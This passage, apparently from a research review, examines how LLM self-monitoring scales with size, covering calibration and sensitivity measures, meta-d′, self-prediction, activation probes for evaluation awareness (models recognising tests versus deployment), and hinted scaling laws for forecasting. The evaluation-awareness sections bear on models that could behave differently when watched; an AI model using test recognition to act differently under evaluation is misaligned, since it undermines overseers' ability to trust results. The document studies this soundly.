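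Anomaly detection would be enough for some purposes. A developer who wants a warning when someone tampers with a model might accept false alarms from strange prompts. But a model that detects only anomalies couldn't report its ordinary beliefs and goals. Detection of injected concepts could therefore rise steeply without the model getting any better at reporting what it is trying to do. Ferrara similarly notes that results for imposed changes in his own study support conclusions about undisturbed computation only indirectly.

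## Confidence in one's own answers across model sizes

Researchers test whether a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones by comparing its confidence in each. Confidence is a number rather than a yes or no, so these tests avoid some of the scoring problems of concept injection experiments.

### Four Anthropic models in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model answers a question, then is given its answer and asked whether it is true. The probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence. In the second, the model is given only the question, and an extra output predicts the probability that it will answer correctly. To train this output, the researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each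 question and trained the prediction towards the fraction that were right.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. On multiple-choice questions, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Larger models were also generally better at judging their own answers and at predicting which questions they could answer. The 52B model had an extra output that predicted whether it could answer a question. On trivia, this output had an AUROC of 0.864, meaning that it scored a question the model could answer above one it couldn't about 86% of the time. After training on trivia alone, its predictions carried over only partly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.606 on story completion.

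Wei and colleagues list the first of these tasks as an emergent ability. However, self-evaluation mostly improved as models grew on Kadavath and colleagues' own measures, although four sizes are too few to rule out a steep rise between two of them.

One exception was programming problems, where the Brier score (the squared error of the model's confidence, so lower is better) did not improve with size. This score can hide a trend because it also depends on how often the model is right. The small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a small model could score well by giving every program low confidence. If 1% of a model's programs work and it always gives a confidence of 1%, its Brier score is about 0.01. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% scores 0.25, although it is no worse at distinguishing working programs from broken ones.

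Larger models also had a harder task when judging their own answers. Models of every size were better at telling right from wrong among small models' answers than among large models' answers, presumably because small models' mistakes were more obvious.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is about the level of a model's confidence. Sensitivity is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

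ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives an example in which ECE and AUROC rank two models in opposite orders. Model A is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, but its AUROC is 1, so a user could avoid every wrong answer by accepting only those with 95% confidence.

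Kadavath and colleagues saw a milder version of this split. Giving the model more worked examples of true-or-false judgments mainly improved its calibration and had less effect on AUROC. A plot of calibration against model size therefore doesn't show how sensitivity changes with size.

### Effects of post-training

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at assistants that Anthropic had made from these models by reinforcement learning. The assistants seemed badly calibrated, but dividing all their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. In a question with two options, a gap of 5 between the logits means 99% confidence, and the division reduces the gap to 2, which means 88%. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. In a case like this, post-training has inflated the model's confidence without damaging its ability to tell right answers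 from wrong ones.

Later studies differ on how often post-training worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found post-trained models significantly worse calibrated than base models, regardless of chat format, and attributes this to post-training. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and post-trained models. Calibration was worse after post-training in five pairs and better in three, including Qwen2.5 7B, where the expected calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

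Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Post-training generally improved sensitivity and worsened calibration when confidence was measured from the logits or from how often the model repeated an answer. It improved calibration when the model was asked to state its confidence, but stated percentages were still the worst calibrated of the measures tested. Models favoured multiples of five and sometimes reported less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

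Terranova and colleagues found that calibration improved with size for both base and post-trained models. But *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tended to match the logits more closely as size increased only in base models. In post-trained models, the match stayed flat or declined. Larger post-trained models often had internal confidence close to 1 on everything, which left little variation for their stated confidence to match. Someone who plotted only post-trained models could conclude that this form of self-monitoring stops growing with size, when the cause may be that internal confidence is already near its maximum.

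### Separating self-monitoring from skill

AUROC depends on how good the model is at the task, though not on its general level of confidence. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and is very sure about glowing reviews and unsure about mixed ones. If a better model gets stronger evidence from every review, it will tend to have more evidence behind its right answers and very little behind its few errors. Its confidence will then separate right answers from errors better, even if it uses its evidence no more efficiently than the weaker model.

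Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. Here d′ describes the task itself, such as how well the model tells positive reviews from negative ones, and meta-d′ describes the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence to rate confidence, would need in order to produce the ratings actually observed. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

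M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

A model with a d′ of 2 and no bias towards either answer labels 84% of positive reviews and 16% of negative reviews as positive, so it is right 84% of the time. If it used all its evidence when rating its confidence, its AUROC would be 0.80. If its actual AUROC is 0.72, its meta-d′ is 1.4, because an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4 would produce that AUROC. Its M-ratio is then 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, which means its ratings are as informative as if it had lost 30% of its sensitivity between answering and rating.

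The next table gives the AUROC that signal detection theory predicts for models of increasing skill, assuming finely graded confidence and no bias.

| d′ on the task | Accuracy | AUROC if the M-ratio is 1 | AUROC if the M-ratio is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In each column, the AUROC rises steadily while the efficiency of self-monitoring stays the same. The inefficient monitor with a d′ of 3 scores slightly higher than the perfectly efficient one with a d′ of 2. AUROC on confidence can therefore make self-monitoring appear to grow when only the model's skill has improved, whereas exact-match scoring can hide real growth.

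Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found this pattern in commercial models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three two-way tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences each, and asked for confidence on a five-point scale. These are DeepSeek's results:

| Task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
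| Spoken or written source | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Whether someone has deleted a "the" | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

DeepSeek monitors itself well on the first task and barely at all on the third when judged by AUROC, but its M-ratio doesn't differ significantly between the two. Skill doesn't explain the whole fall in AUROC, because coarse confidence ratings also lower it, and the models used the full confidence scale only on the first task. DeepSeek's meta-d′ of 1.65 on the second task would give an AUROC of about 0.75 with finely graded confidence, rather than 0.63.

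GPT-5's M-ratio was between 0.83 and 0.87 on all three tasks, while Mistral's ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. The M-ratio can therefore differ between models, and it can vary with the task for a single model. The comparison can't show a trend with size, because the models come from three companies and differ in much more than size.

### Where the M-ratio fails

The M-ratio has weaknesses too, and they are worst for small models, where good data matters most for estimating a trend. Small models tend to have a low d′, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unstable result. If meta-d′ is 0.5 and the estimate of d′ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the M-ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.83.

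Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama 3 8B twice on the same 3,000 questions, with its parameters stored at a different numerical precision each time. Of the four subjects, arts had the lowest M-ratio at the lower precision (0.61) and the highest at the higher precision (1.54). The subjects' AUROC ranking did not change. In both runs, d′ was below 0.9 for every subject.

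Those were open questions, which cause a more basic problem. The standard calculation needs a choice between two alternatives, such as positive and negative, to give a d′ for the task. An open trivia question has no such choice. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli explains that researchers who force such data into the formula end up calculating d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness. The M-ratio then stays close to 1 whatever the model does. He has dropped it for open questions in favour of the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

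I(correct; confidence) / H(correct),

where I is mutual information and H is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of whether an answer is right.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that every model tested had a higher M-ratio when it rated its confidence from 0 to 20 rather than from 0 to 100. A trend assembled from studies with different rating scales could therefore rise or fall only because the scales differ.

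Errors in marking answers can also create a trend. Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with four models ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. But the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence. After correction, the rank correlation was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on another. The same bias could distort comparisons between model sizes if answer length varies with size.

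With the corrected marking, the base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.847 and the post-trained version 0.833, so post-training did not improve self-monitoring in this model, although it raised accuracy from 48% to 58%.

### Trends within model families

Liu and colleagues' survey reports a link between size and metacognitive ability, though it rests on few data points. The survey also cites work by Advani in which prompts to reflect could harm reasoning models below a threshold of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. These small models corrected some of their errors but introduced new ones. This tests how models act on their doubts, and a model could recognize a wrong answer without being able to produce a better one. Liu and colleagues also suggest that weaker instruction-following could explain why small models in another study responded less to prompts to reflect.

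A more direct comparison comes from Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, who gave 20 models a set of tasks and asked after each answer whether they wanted to keep or withdraw it. The score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. On the task designed to measure self-monitoring, the three families with several sizes showed three different trends:

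| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80B, 235B, 480B) | 30.1 points | 21.8 points | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 (nano, mini, full) | 17.1 points | 22.4 points | 27.7 points |
| Gemma (1B, 12B, 27B) | 18.3 points | 18.3 points | 16.7 points |

Cacioli concludes that no universal rule links size to self-monitoring, but the numbers are too uncertain to establish the separate trends. Each model answered the task's 90 questions only once. If a model got 20 of them wrong and withdrew 30% of those answers, the standard error of that percentage alone would be about 10 points, more than most of the differences in the table. Even in random order, three different scores will rise or fall steadily one time in three.

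The decline in Qwen also disappears in the average over five tasks, where the three models score 29.5, 23.1 and 31.2 points. The largest is a coding model, so it differs from the others in training as well as size. GPT-5.4's average still rises, from 5.1 to 23.0 to 27.9 points, but most of the increase now comes between the first two models. The same family can therefore show an even rise or a jump, depending on which tasks the researcher includes.

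The problem of a strict criterion also arises with the keep-or-withdraw question. Four Gemini models and a Qwen reasoning model kept nearly all their answers and scored close to zero. Their confidence might still have separated right answers from wrong ones, but the score can't measure this if a model is never unsure enough to withdraw an answer. Zhipu's GLM-5 scored zero on one task and 59 points on another.

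*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) combined several measures of confidence quality with several ways of eliciting confidence, and found that quality improved only mildly with model size. The improvement often varied with the method and the model. These results don't show a particular size at which models' confidence starts to track whether their answers are right.

### A reported threshold at 14 billion parameters

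*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* reports a threshold. The study covers six supposed metacognitive states, including awareness of being evaluated, assessment of one's own capability, and perceived risk. For each state, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different introductions. For self-assessed capability, for example, one introduction described the model as an expert in mathematics and the other described it as a small model that often made mistakes. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell the two versions apart.

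| Model | Average accuracy | Range over the six states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 50–71% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 80–88% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 99–100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 74% | 43–100% |

Guessing would score 50%. The study describes a "phase transition", with all six states clearly readable only above roughly 10 billion parameters. But it tested no model between 0.6B and 14B, a 23-fold gap. The evidence for a threshold in that range comes entirely from one very small model, so the ability could have appeared at 1B or grown evenly up to 14B.

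If the Qwen scores suggest a steep rise anywhere, it comes after the supposed threshold. Average accuracy increases by about 16 points per tenfold increase in size between 0.6B and 14B, and by about 45 points per tenfold increase between 14B and 30B. On a logarithmic size axis, a straight line from the smallest model to the 30B one would pass through 93% at 14B, above the observed 85%.

That rise is doubtful too, because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, whereas the 14B model uses all of its parameters. If the models are ordered by parameters in use, accuracy rises from 63% to 100%, falls to 85%, and returns to 100%. The two models differ in design, so it isn't clear which ordering is right.

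The accuracies are also uncertain. The researchers held back a fifth of the 400 prompts for testing, and with 80 prompts a score of 63% has a margin of about 11 points either way. They also report the score from the best layer, which biases the results upward. The Llama results look even less certain. All six are multiples of one seventh, as they would be if the test had used only seven prompts. A score of 43% from the best layer is hard to explain otherwise.

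A larger problem is that the two introductions use different words, so any reader could tell them apart. The classifier can do the same using activations that show the model has processed its prompt, which Singh and colleagues would not count as privileged access. The measure does not depend on whether the model is good at mathematics or knows which of its answers are right.

The study offers two arguments that the classifiers found something more general. First, they still averaged 81% accuracy across the Qwen models on questions from a different subject. But the researchers reused the same introductions, so a classifier that had learned their wording would also pass this test. The second, stronger argument is that adding the "expert" direction to the 14B model's activations raised its accuracy on maths problems from 25% to 44%, which suggests that the direction affects how the model works.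 If this test used 16 questions, as another of the study's steering tests did, the increase would be only three more right answers. A direction can also improve performance without carrying any information about it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested self-prediction by asking models about properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a number would be even or odd. Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

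Accurate predictions of a model's own behaviour don't by themselves show self-knowledge, because the training examples could teach any model the same patterns. To test for this, the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour and compared its predictions with Llama's own. Llama's predictions were 17 points more accurate, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. The advantage did not extend to harder cases, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

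GPT-3.5 did notably worse than GPT-4o and Llama 70B after the same training. The gap might be due to its size, which OpenAI has not published, or to some other difference between the models.

GPT-4o is also quite different from Llama, and a more similar model might have predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. If so, the predictions would rest on what similar models have in common and wouldn't require access to a model's own state. Liu and colleagues mention that Song and colleagues also studied models' knowledge of language, separately from their work on temperature, and reached a negative conclusion about introspection.

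In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models of identical design that were trained on different mixtures of text. On trivia questions that only one of the two could answer, each model gave an average probability of knowing the answer that was 5 to 7 points higher for the questions it could answer than for the others. The researchers then trained each model to predict which questions a particular model could answer. Both predicted the first model's results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863, but the second model was better at predicting its own results, at 0.872 against 0.846. So the models had little or no advantage over such a similar model in predicting their own results. Because both were the same size, the experiment can't show whether the advantage grows with scale.

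One report describes a change between generations. According to Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could describe how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not. But both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave informative reports of this kind after Plunkett and colleagues trained them on choices, so GPT-4o's failure in one set-up doesn't mean that it lacked the ability altogether. Giving both generations the same training and then asking for the weights would show how much of the difference remains.

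## Awareness of being tested across model sizes

Several apparent jumps in self-monitoring looked smoother once researchers measured them better. For evaluation awareness, by contrast, the first study to compare many model sizes reported a smooth rise, but that pattern did not hold when another researcher tested other model families, including one at six sizes.

### A power law from four families

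Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law. They say they tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS families, but they name only about ten.

The researchers measured awareness from each model's activations rather than its answers. Each model read 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each paired with one answer that fits a test and one that fits deployment (ordinary use). At every layer, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the deployment answers from the average for the test answers, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a probe. They then gave the model 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half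 from deployment, and scored each prompt by how far its activations pointed along the probe. The AUROC of these scores measures how well the probe separates the two kinds of prompt. A model's final score was the distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at the best layer.

Under a power law, this distance would equal cN^β, where N is the number of parameters and c and β are constants. Chaudhary and colleagues don't give a value for β or any measure of fit, and their graph shows only a smoothed trend line. No rising power law can hold for long here, because the distance can't exceed 0.5, yet they say the law allows forecasts for larger models. If the distance were 0.1 at 1 billion parameters and 0.3 at 70 billion, for example, the law would predict perfect separation at about 500 billion and impossible scores beyond that.

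The trend also depends on leaving out Qwen 2.5, which the researchers tested but moved to an appendix. Its smaller models scored unusually high, and its scores did not rise with size. Chaudhary and colleagues justified the exclusion partly by citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. But the abstract of their forum post, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, describes a plan to examine the Qwen and Llama families. They dropped one of those two families because its results didn't fit, and the study includes only two sizes of Llama. They kept Gemma 3 27B, although it also departed from the trend.

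### Six sizes of Qwen

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to 11 models, using the same 400 prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment. The table gives the depth at which the probe worked best, from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last).

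| Model | Best AUROC of the probe | Depth of the best layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
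| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

None of the three families shows a steady rise. Qwen's score rises, drops at 7B and then partly recovers, while Gemma's falls throughout. Testing only three Qwen models could have shown a steady trend in either direction, because scores rise across the three smallest and fall across the 3B, 14B and 32B models. Testing too few sizes can therefore hide an irregular pattern, just as it can make a smooth curve look like a step.

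Manek also checked whether Qwen's results came from memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of a question, no model came close to reproducing the rest. All 11 models also found these prompts harder to predict than similar ones from another part of the dataset. These results count against simple memorization, though models may still have learned from general writing about AI tests.

### Which reversals exceed the noise

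With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.025 for an AUROC near 0.75 and about 0.035 for the difference between two models' scores. The next table divides each change by its standard error, treating the two scores as independent. A result above 2 would be unusual if the models' true scores were equal. The last column comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which used the same probe method on a subset of the same task.

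| Comparison | Change in AUROC | Change divided by standard error | Change found by Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | +0.081 | 2.4 | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B to 7B | −0.102 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B to 14B | +0.064 | 1.8 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | −0.096 | 2.6 | +0.020 |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 27B | −0.074 | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | −0.170 | 4.6 | Not tested |
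| Llama 3.2, 1B to 3B | −0.179 | 5.6 | −0.164 |

The fall in Llama is well beyond sampling error, and a second group also found it. But it covers only two sizes, and Nayan and colleagues found it only in the post-trained models; the base versions scored 0.770 and 0.757. Gemma's total fall is also too large for sampling error, but the second study did not find the first half of it. Qwen's drop at 7B exceeds sampling error but still needs a second measurement, and its recovery at 14B could be chance.

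Differences in set-up add noise beyond sampling error. The two studies' scores for Gemma 2 2B differ by 0.07. Nayan and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and the best AUROC changed by up to 0.05 although the parameters were the same. A drop of 0.10 between two models is weaker evidence of a real difference when changes in set-up can account for half of it.

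Both original studies report the score from the best layer, which inflates every result. This can't easily explain the falls, because larger models usually have more layers to choose from and should benefit more. But the studies summarise the layers differently. Chaudhary and colleagues use the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which also counts layers where the probe separates the prompts in the wrong direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), the highest AUROC in Phi-3 rises only from 0.70 in the smaller model to 0.73 in the larger one. The largest distance from 0.5 rises from 0.20 to 0.28, because one of the larger model's layers has an AUROC of 0.22.

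Manek's results are enough to reject a power law that holds in every family. The results don't show that Chaudhary and colleagues measured their own models wrongly, because they left out the only family the two studies share. Manek says the earlier study typically had one or two sizes per family, but it had five sizes of Gemma 3. Part of the rise in Gemma 3's scores has held up. For post-trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Singh and Chaudhary report best scores of 0.61, 0.75 and 0.79, and Nayan and colleagues report 0.68, 0.76 and 0.81. The base models, however, scored 0.76, 0.77 and 0.70.

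The Qwen scores also don't rule out a modest rise. A straight line fitted to all six falls by 0.01 per tenfold increase in model size, but the scores scatter so much that the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.10 to +0.08.

Qwen 2.5 can produce a very regular trend when researchers have enough data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven Qwen 2.5 models, using up to a million labelled examples and 36,000 test items. They measured the probe's error as 1 − AUROC, which can keep shrinking without reaching an impossible value. It fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, close to

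error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22), with N in billions of parameters.

On a logarithmic scale, this law accounted for 94% of the variation. With few labels, all seven models performed near chance. The smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error, while the largest needed 240. Wu and Wei did not test evaluation awareness, so its true trend could still be irregular. But a probe built from 203 questions and tested on 400 prompts gives much noisier measurements than theirs.

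### What the probe reads and what the model answers

Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen, it is near the end of the network at 1.5B and 3B, in the middle at 7B, and at the very start at 14B and 32B. Gemma 2's best layer is also earlier at 27B, while in both Llama models it is in the middle. Manek suggests that small models may need most of their layers to make the distinction, while large models represent it as a general property of the prompt from early on.

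The 14B result has a simpler explanation, which is that test and deployment prompts probably differ enough in wording for even an irrelevant probe direction to separate them. Manek computes the probe at the answer token, "A" or "B", and reads activations as they enter each layer. The best layer, by Manek's count, is the first of 48, where each token enters with only its own word vector. A probe computed there can reflect only the difference between the letters "A" and "B", yet it reached an AUROC of 0.754. Leaving out this layer could only lower the 14B model's score, so it would not restore a rising trend.

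A low probe score doesn't mean the information is missing, either. In Gemma 2 9B, where the usual probe scored 0.707, Nayan and colleagues trained a classifier directly on labelled prompts from the dataset, and it scored 0.996 on prompts it had not seen. The usual probe tests only whether a direction learned from questions about being tested also separates a different set of prompts. Gemma 2's scores could decline because that direction transfers less well.

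Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score, 0.873, but when asked whether it was being tested, it was right only 50.8% of the time. That figure excludes the 40% of prompts to which it gave no usable answer. Manek did not report the logits, so a bias toward one answer may also have hidden a difference between the two kinds of prompt.

From Qwen 3B to Qwen 7B, the probe score falls by 0.10 while the share of correct answers rises from 47.5% to 59.0%, a change of more than three standard errors. Someone who looked only at the answers might have reported that evaluation awareness emerges at 7B.

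Models also rarely mention tests unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The best probe in each model scored above 0.7, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test showed no sign of test awareness. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and what the model wrote was always below 0.19.

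Across more models, performance improves gradually with size. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts and found that AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Within a model family, post-training added 0.05 to 0.17, roughly as much as one or two tenfold increases in parameters. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each company's newest model scored highest. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83. But the choice of question can change a model's score by up to 0.08, and these companies don't publish their models' sizes.

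### Recognising a test and noticing an internal change

A model can recognise a test from cues in the prompt, whereas noticing an injected concept requires privileged access to its own internal states. Evaluation awareness can therefore improve with size simply because larger models are better at interpreting text. Human readers reached an AUROC of 0.819 on the kind of transcripts that Nayan and colleagues used, while the best open model they tested reached 0.714.

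Much of what probes detect may be prompt format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and real chats as deployment. The probe classed 94.5% of the real requests as tests when they were rewritten as benchmark questions. Training on both formats for both kinds of prompt cut this to 7.2%, although that probe could have learned to recognise the datasets the prompts came from. When Nayan and colleagues tested Gemma 3 on Devbunova's prompts, the post-trained models' scores no longer rose with size. The 1B, 4B and 12B models scored 0.75, 0.67 and 0.73.

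Larger models may also recognise tests by a different method. Singh and Chaudhary asked models to explain their classifications, and a second model sorted the explanations. In Gemma 3, the share of explanations that cited a remembered benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose was 1.5% at 1B, 4.5% at 4B and 32.5% at 12B. The best probe score rose much less from 4B to 12B than from 1B to 4B, so a new method could have appeared without a jump in the score. But a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, and three sizes are too few to show how abrupt the change was.

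Evaluation awareness and the detection of injected concepts also develop at different stages of training. In OLMo 3, Heidari and colleagues found that the probe could already separate tests from deployment in the base model, improved during supervised fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same. Macar and colleagues found that the closely related OLMo-3.1-32B began to distinguish injection trials from sham trials only after the next stage, preference optimization. A trend in evaluation awareness, whether smooth or irregular, is therefore a poor guide to how the detection of injected concepts grows with size.

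Studies of concept injection can also have too few models. Hahami and colleagues, for example, tested three sizes of Llama. Researchers using concept injection must also make choices that don't arise in tests of evaluation awareness, such as which concepts to inject and how strongly, so scores could vary even more between models.

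## How to forecast self-monitoring

To forecast an ability, researchers usually fit a curve to the scores of small models and extend it to larger ones. If the small models all score near zero, curves with very different slopes fit them equally well, so the forecast could be almost anything. Yes-or-no tests of concept injection often give near-zero scores. For example, none of the six ordinary Qwen2.5 models in *Same size, different mind* named any injected concept.

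### Abilities that small models barely show

Researchers have found several ways to learn from very low scores. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), Hu and colleagues let a model attempt each problem until it succeeded. This measures success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, but a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time needs about 10,000 attempts per success. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a family of models on different amounts of data from the task and fitted a curve to the effect of that data. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so the overall score stayed flat. Wu and Lo fitted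 easy and hard questions separately and forecast the later rise from models below the threshold. But they located the thresholds by eye and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing these patterns, which is easier than forecasting a new ability.

Some of these methods carry over to self-monitoring. Repeated attempts are unnecessary for a yes-or-no question, because the probability of "yes" can be computed directly from the logits. Sorting by difficulty would suit models like Gemma3-27B, which nearly always detected some concepts and never detected others. Fine-tuning is riskier. When Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models to locate injections, the smallest model had the highest average score, so the trained scores would have suggested the wrong trend with scale.

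### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues made a benchmark easier by a controlled amount, set by a hint level, H. When H is zero, the model takes the original benchmark. As H rises, the model gets more help, until even a small model scores well above zero.

They tried three kinds of hint. *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown. *Masking* shows the whole solution with some words blanked out at random, and H is the fraction left visible. In both cases, the researchers reworded solutions where necessary to remove the final answer. *Logit mixing* adds H times the logits of a stronger teacher model to the model's own before choosing each token. The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B with the full solution in its prompt.

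The main test used Delphi, a series of open models pretrained with twelve different compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). The models have between 447 million and 25 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, models trained with less than about 10²² FLOPs scored close to zero without hints. When shown half the words of each solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%.

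Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level and with model scale, and extra help had much the same effect as extra scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore described both with a single formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining computation or the number of parameters. The function σ gives the formula its S-shape, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. F is a floor, which lets accuracy stay flat until the curve rises above it. A tenfold increase in scale adds β₁ to the sum inside σ, and one unit of hint adds β₂, so a unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in scale. β₃ sets where the rise happens.

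To make a forecast, they fitted the six constants to small models at all hint levels, then set H to zero and C to the scale of the large model. They compared this with the ordinary method, which fits an S-curve to the same small models' scores without hints.

| Forecast | Error of the ordinary curve | Error of the hinted law |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi at 10²³ FLOPs on GSM8K, from models up to 10²⁰ | 13 points | Less than 3 points |
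| Qwen2.5 32B on AIME, from the two smallest models | 88 points | 3.0 points |
| Median over all families and tests | 21 points | 4.3 points |

On AIME, a mathematics competition, the large Delphi model scored 25.9%, about twice what the ordinary curve predicted. When fitted to only the three smallest models, the ordinary curve predicted too high a score. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOPs still left the prediction 12 points too low, because nearly all of those models also scored close to zero.

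Part of the hinted law's success may come from errors that cancel. For most model families, the forecast was the average of a masking forecast and a truncation forecast. In Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were substantially too low at long range, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were too high. Forecasts from two new kinds of hint might not have opposite errors. Logit mixing didn't need averaging in Delphi, but it forecast badly in the post-trained families, where the teacher was a member of the same family and sometimes referred to the hint in its answers.

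Chance differences between training runs also affected forecast accuracy. The logit-mixing forecasts had a mean error of 3.3 points with several random seeds for most budgets, and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget. Studies of self-monitoring almost always have one model per size.

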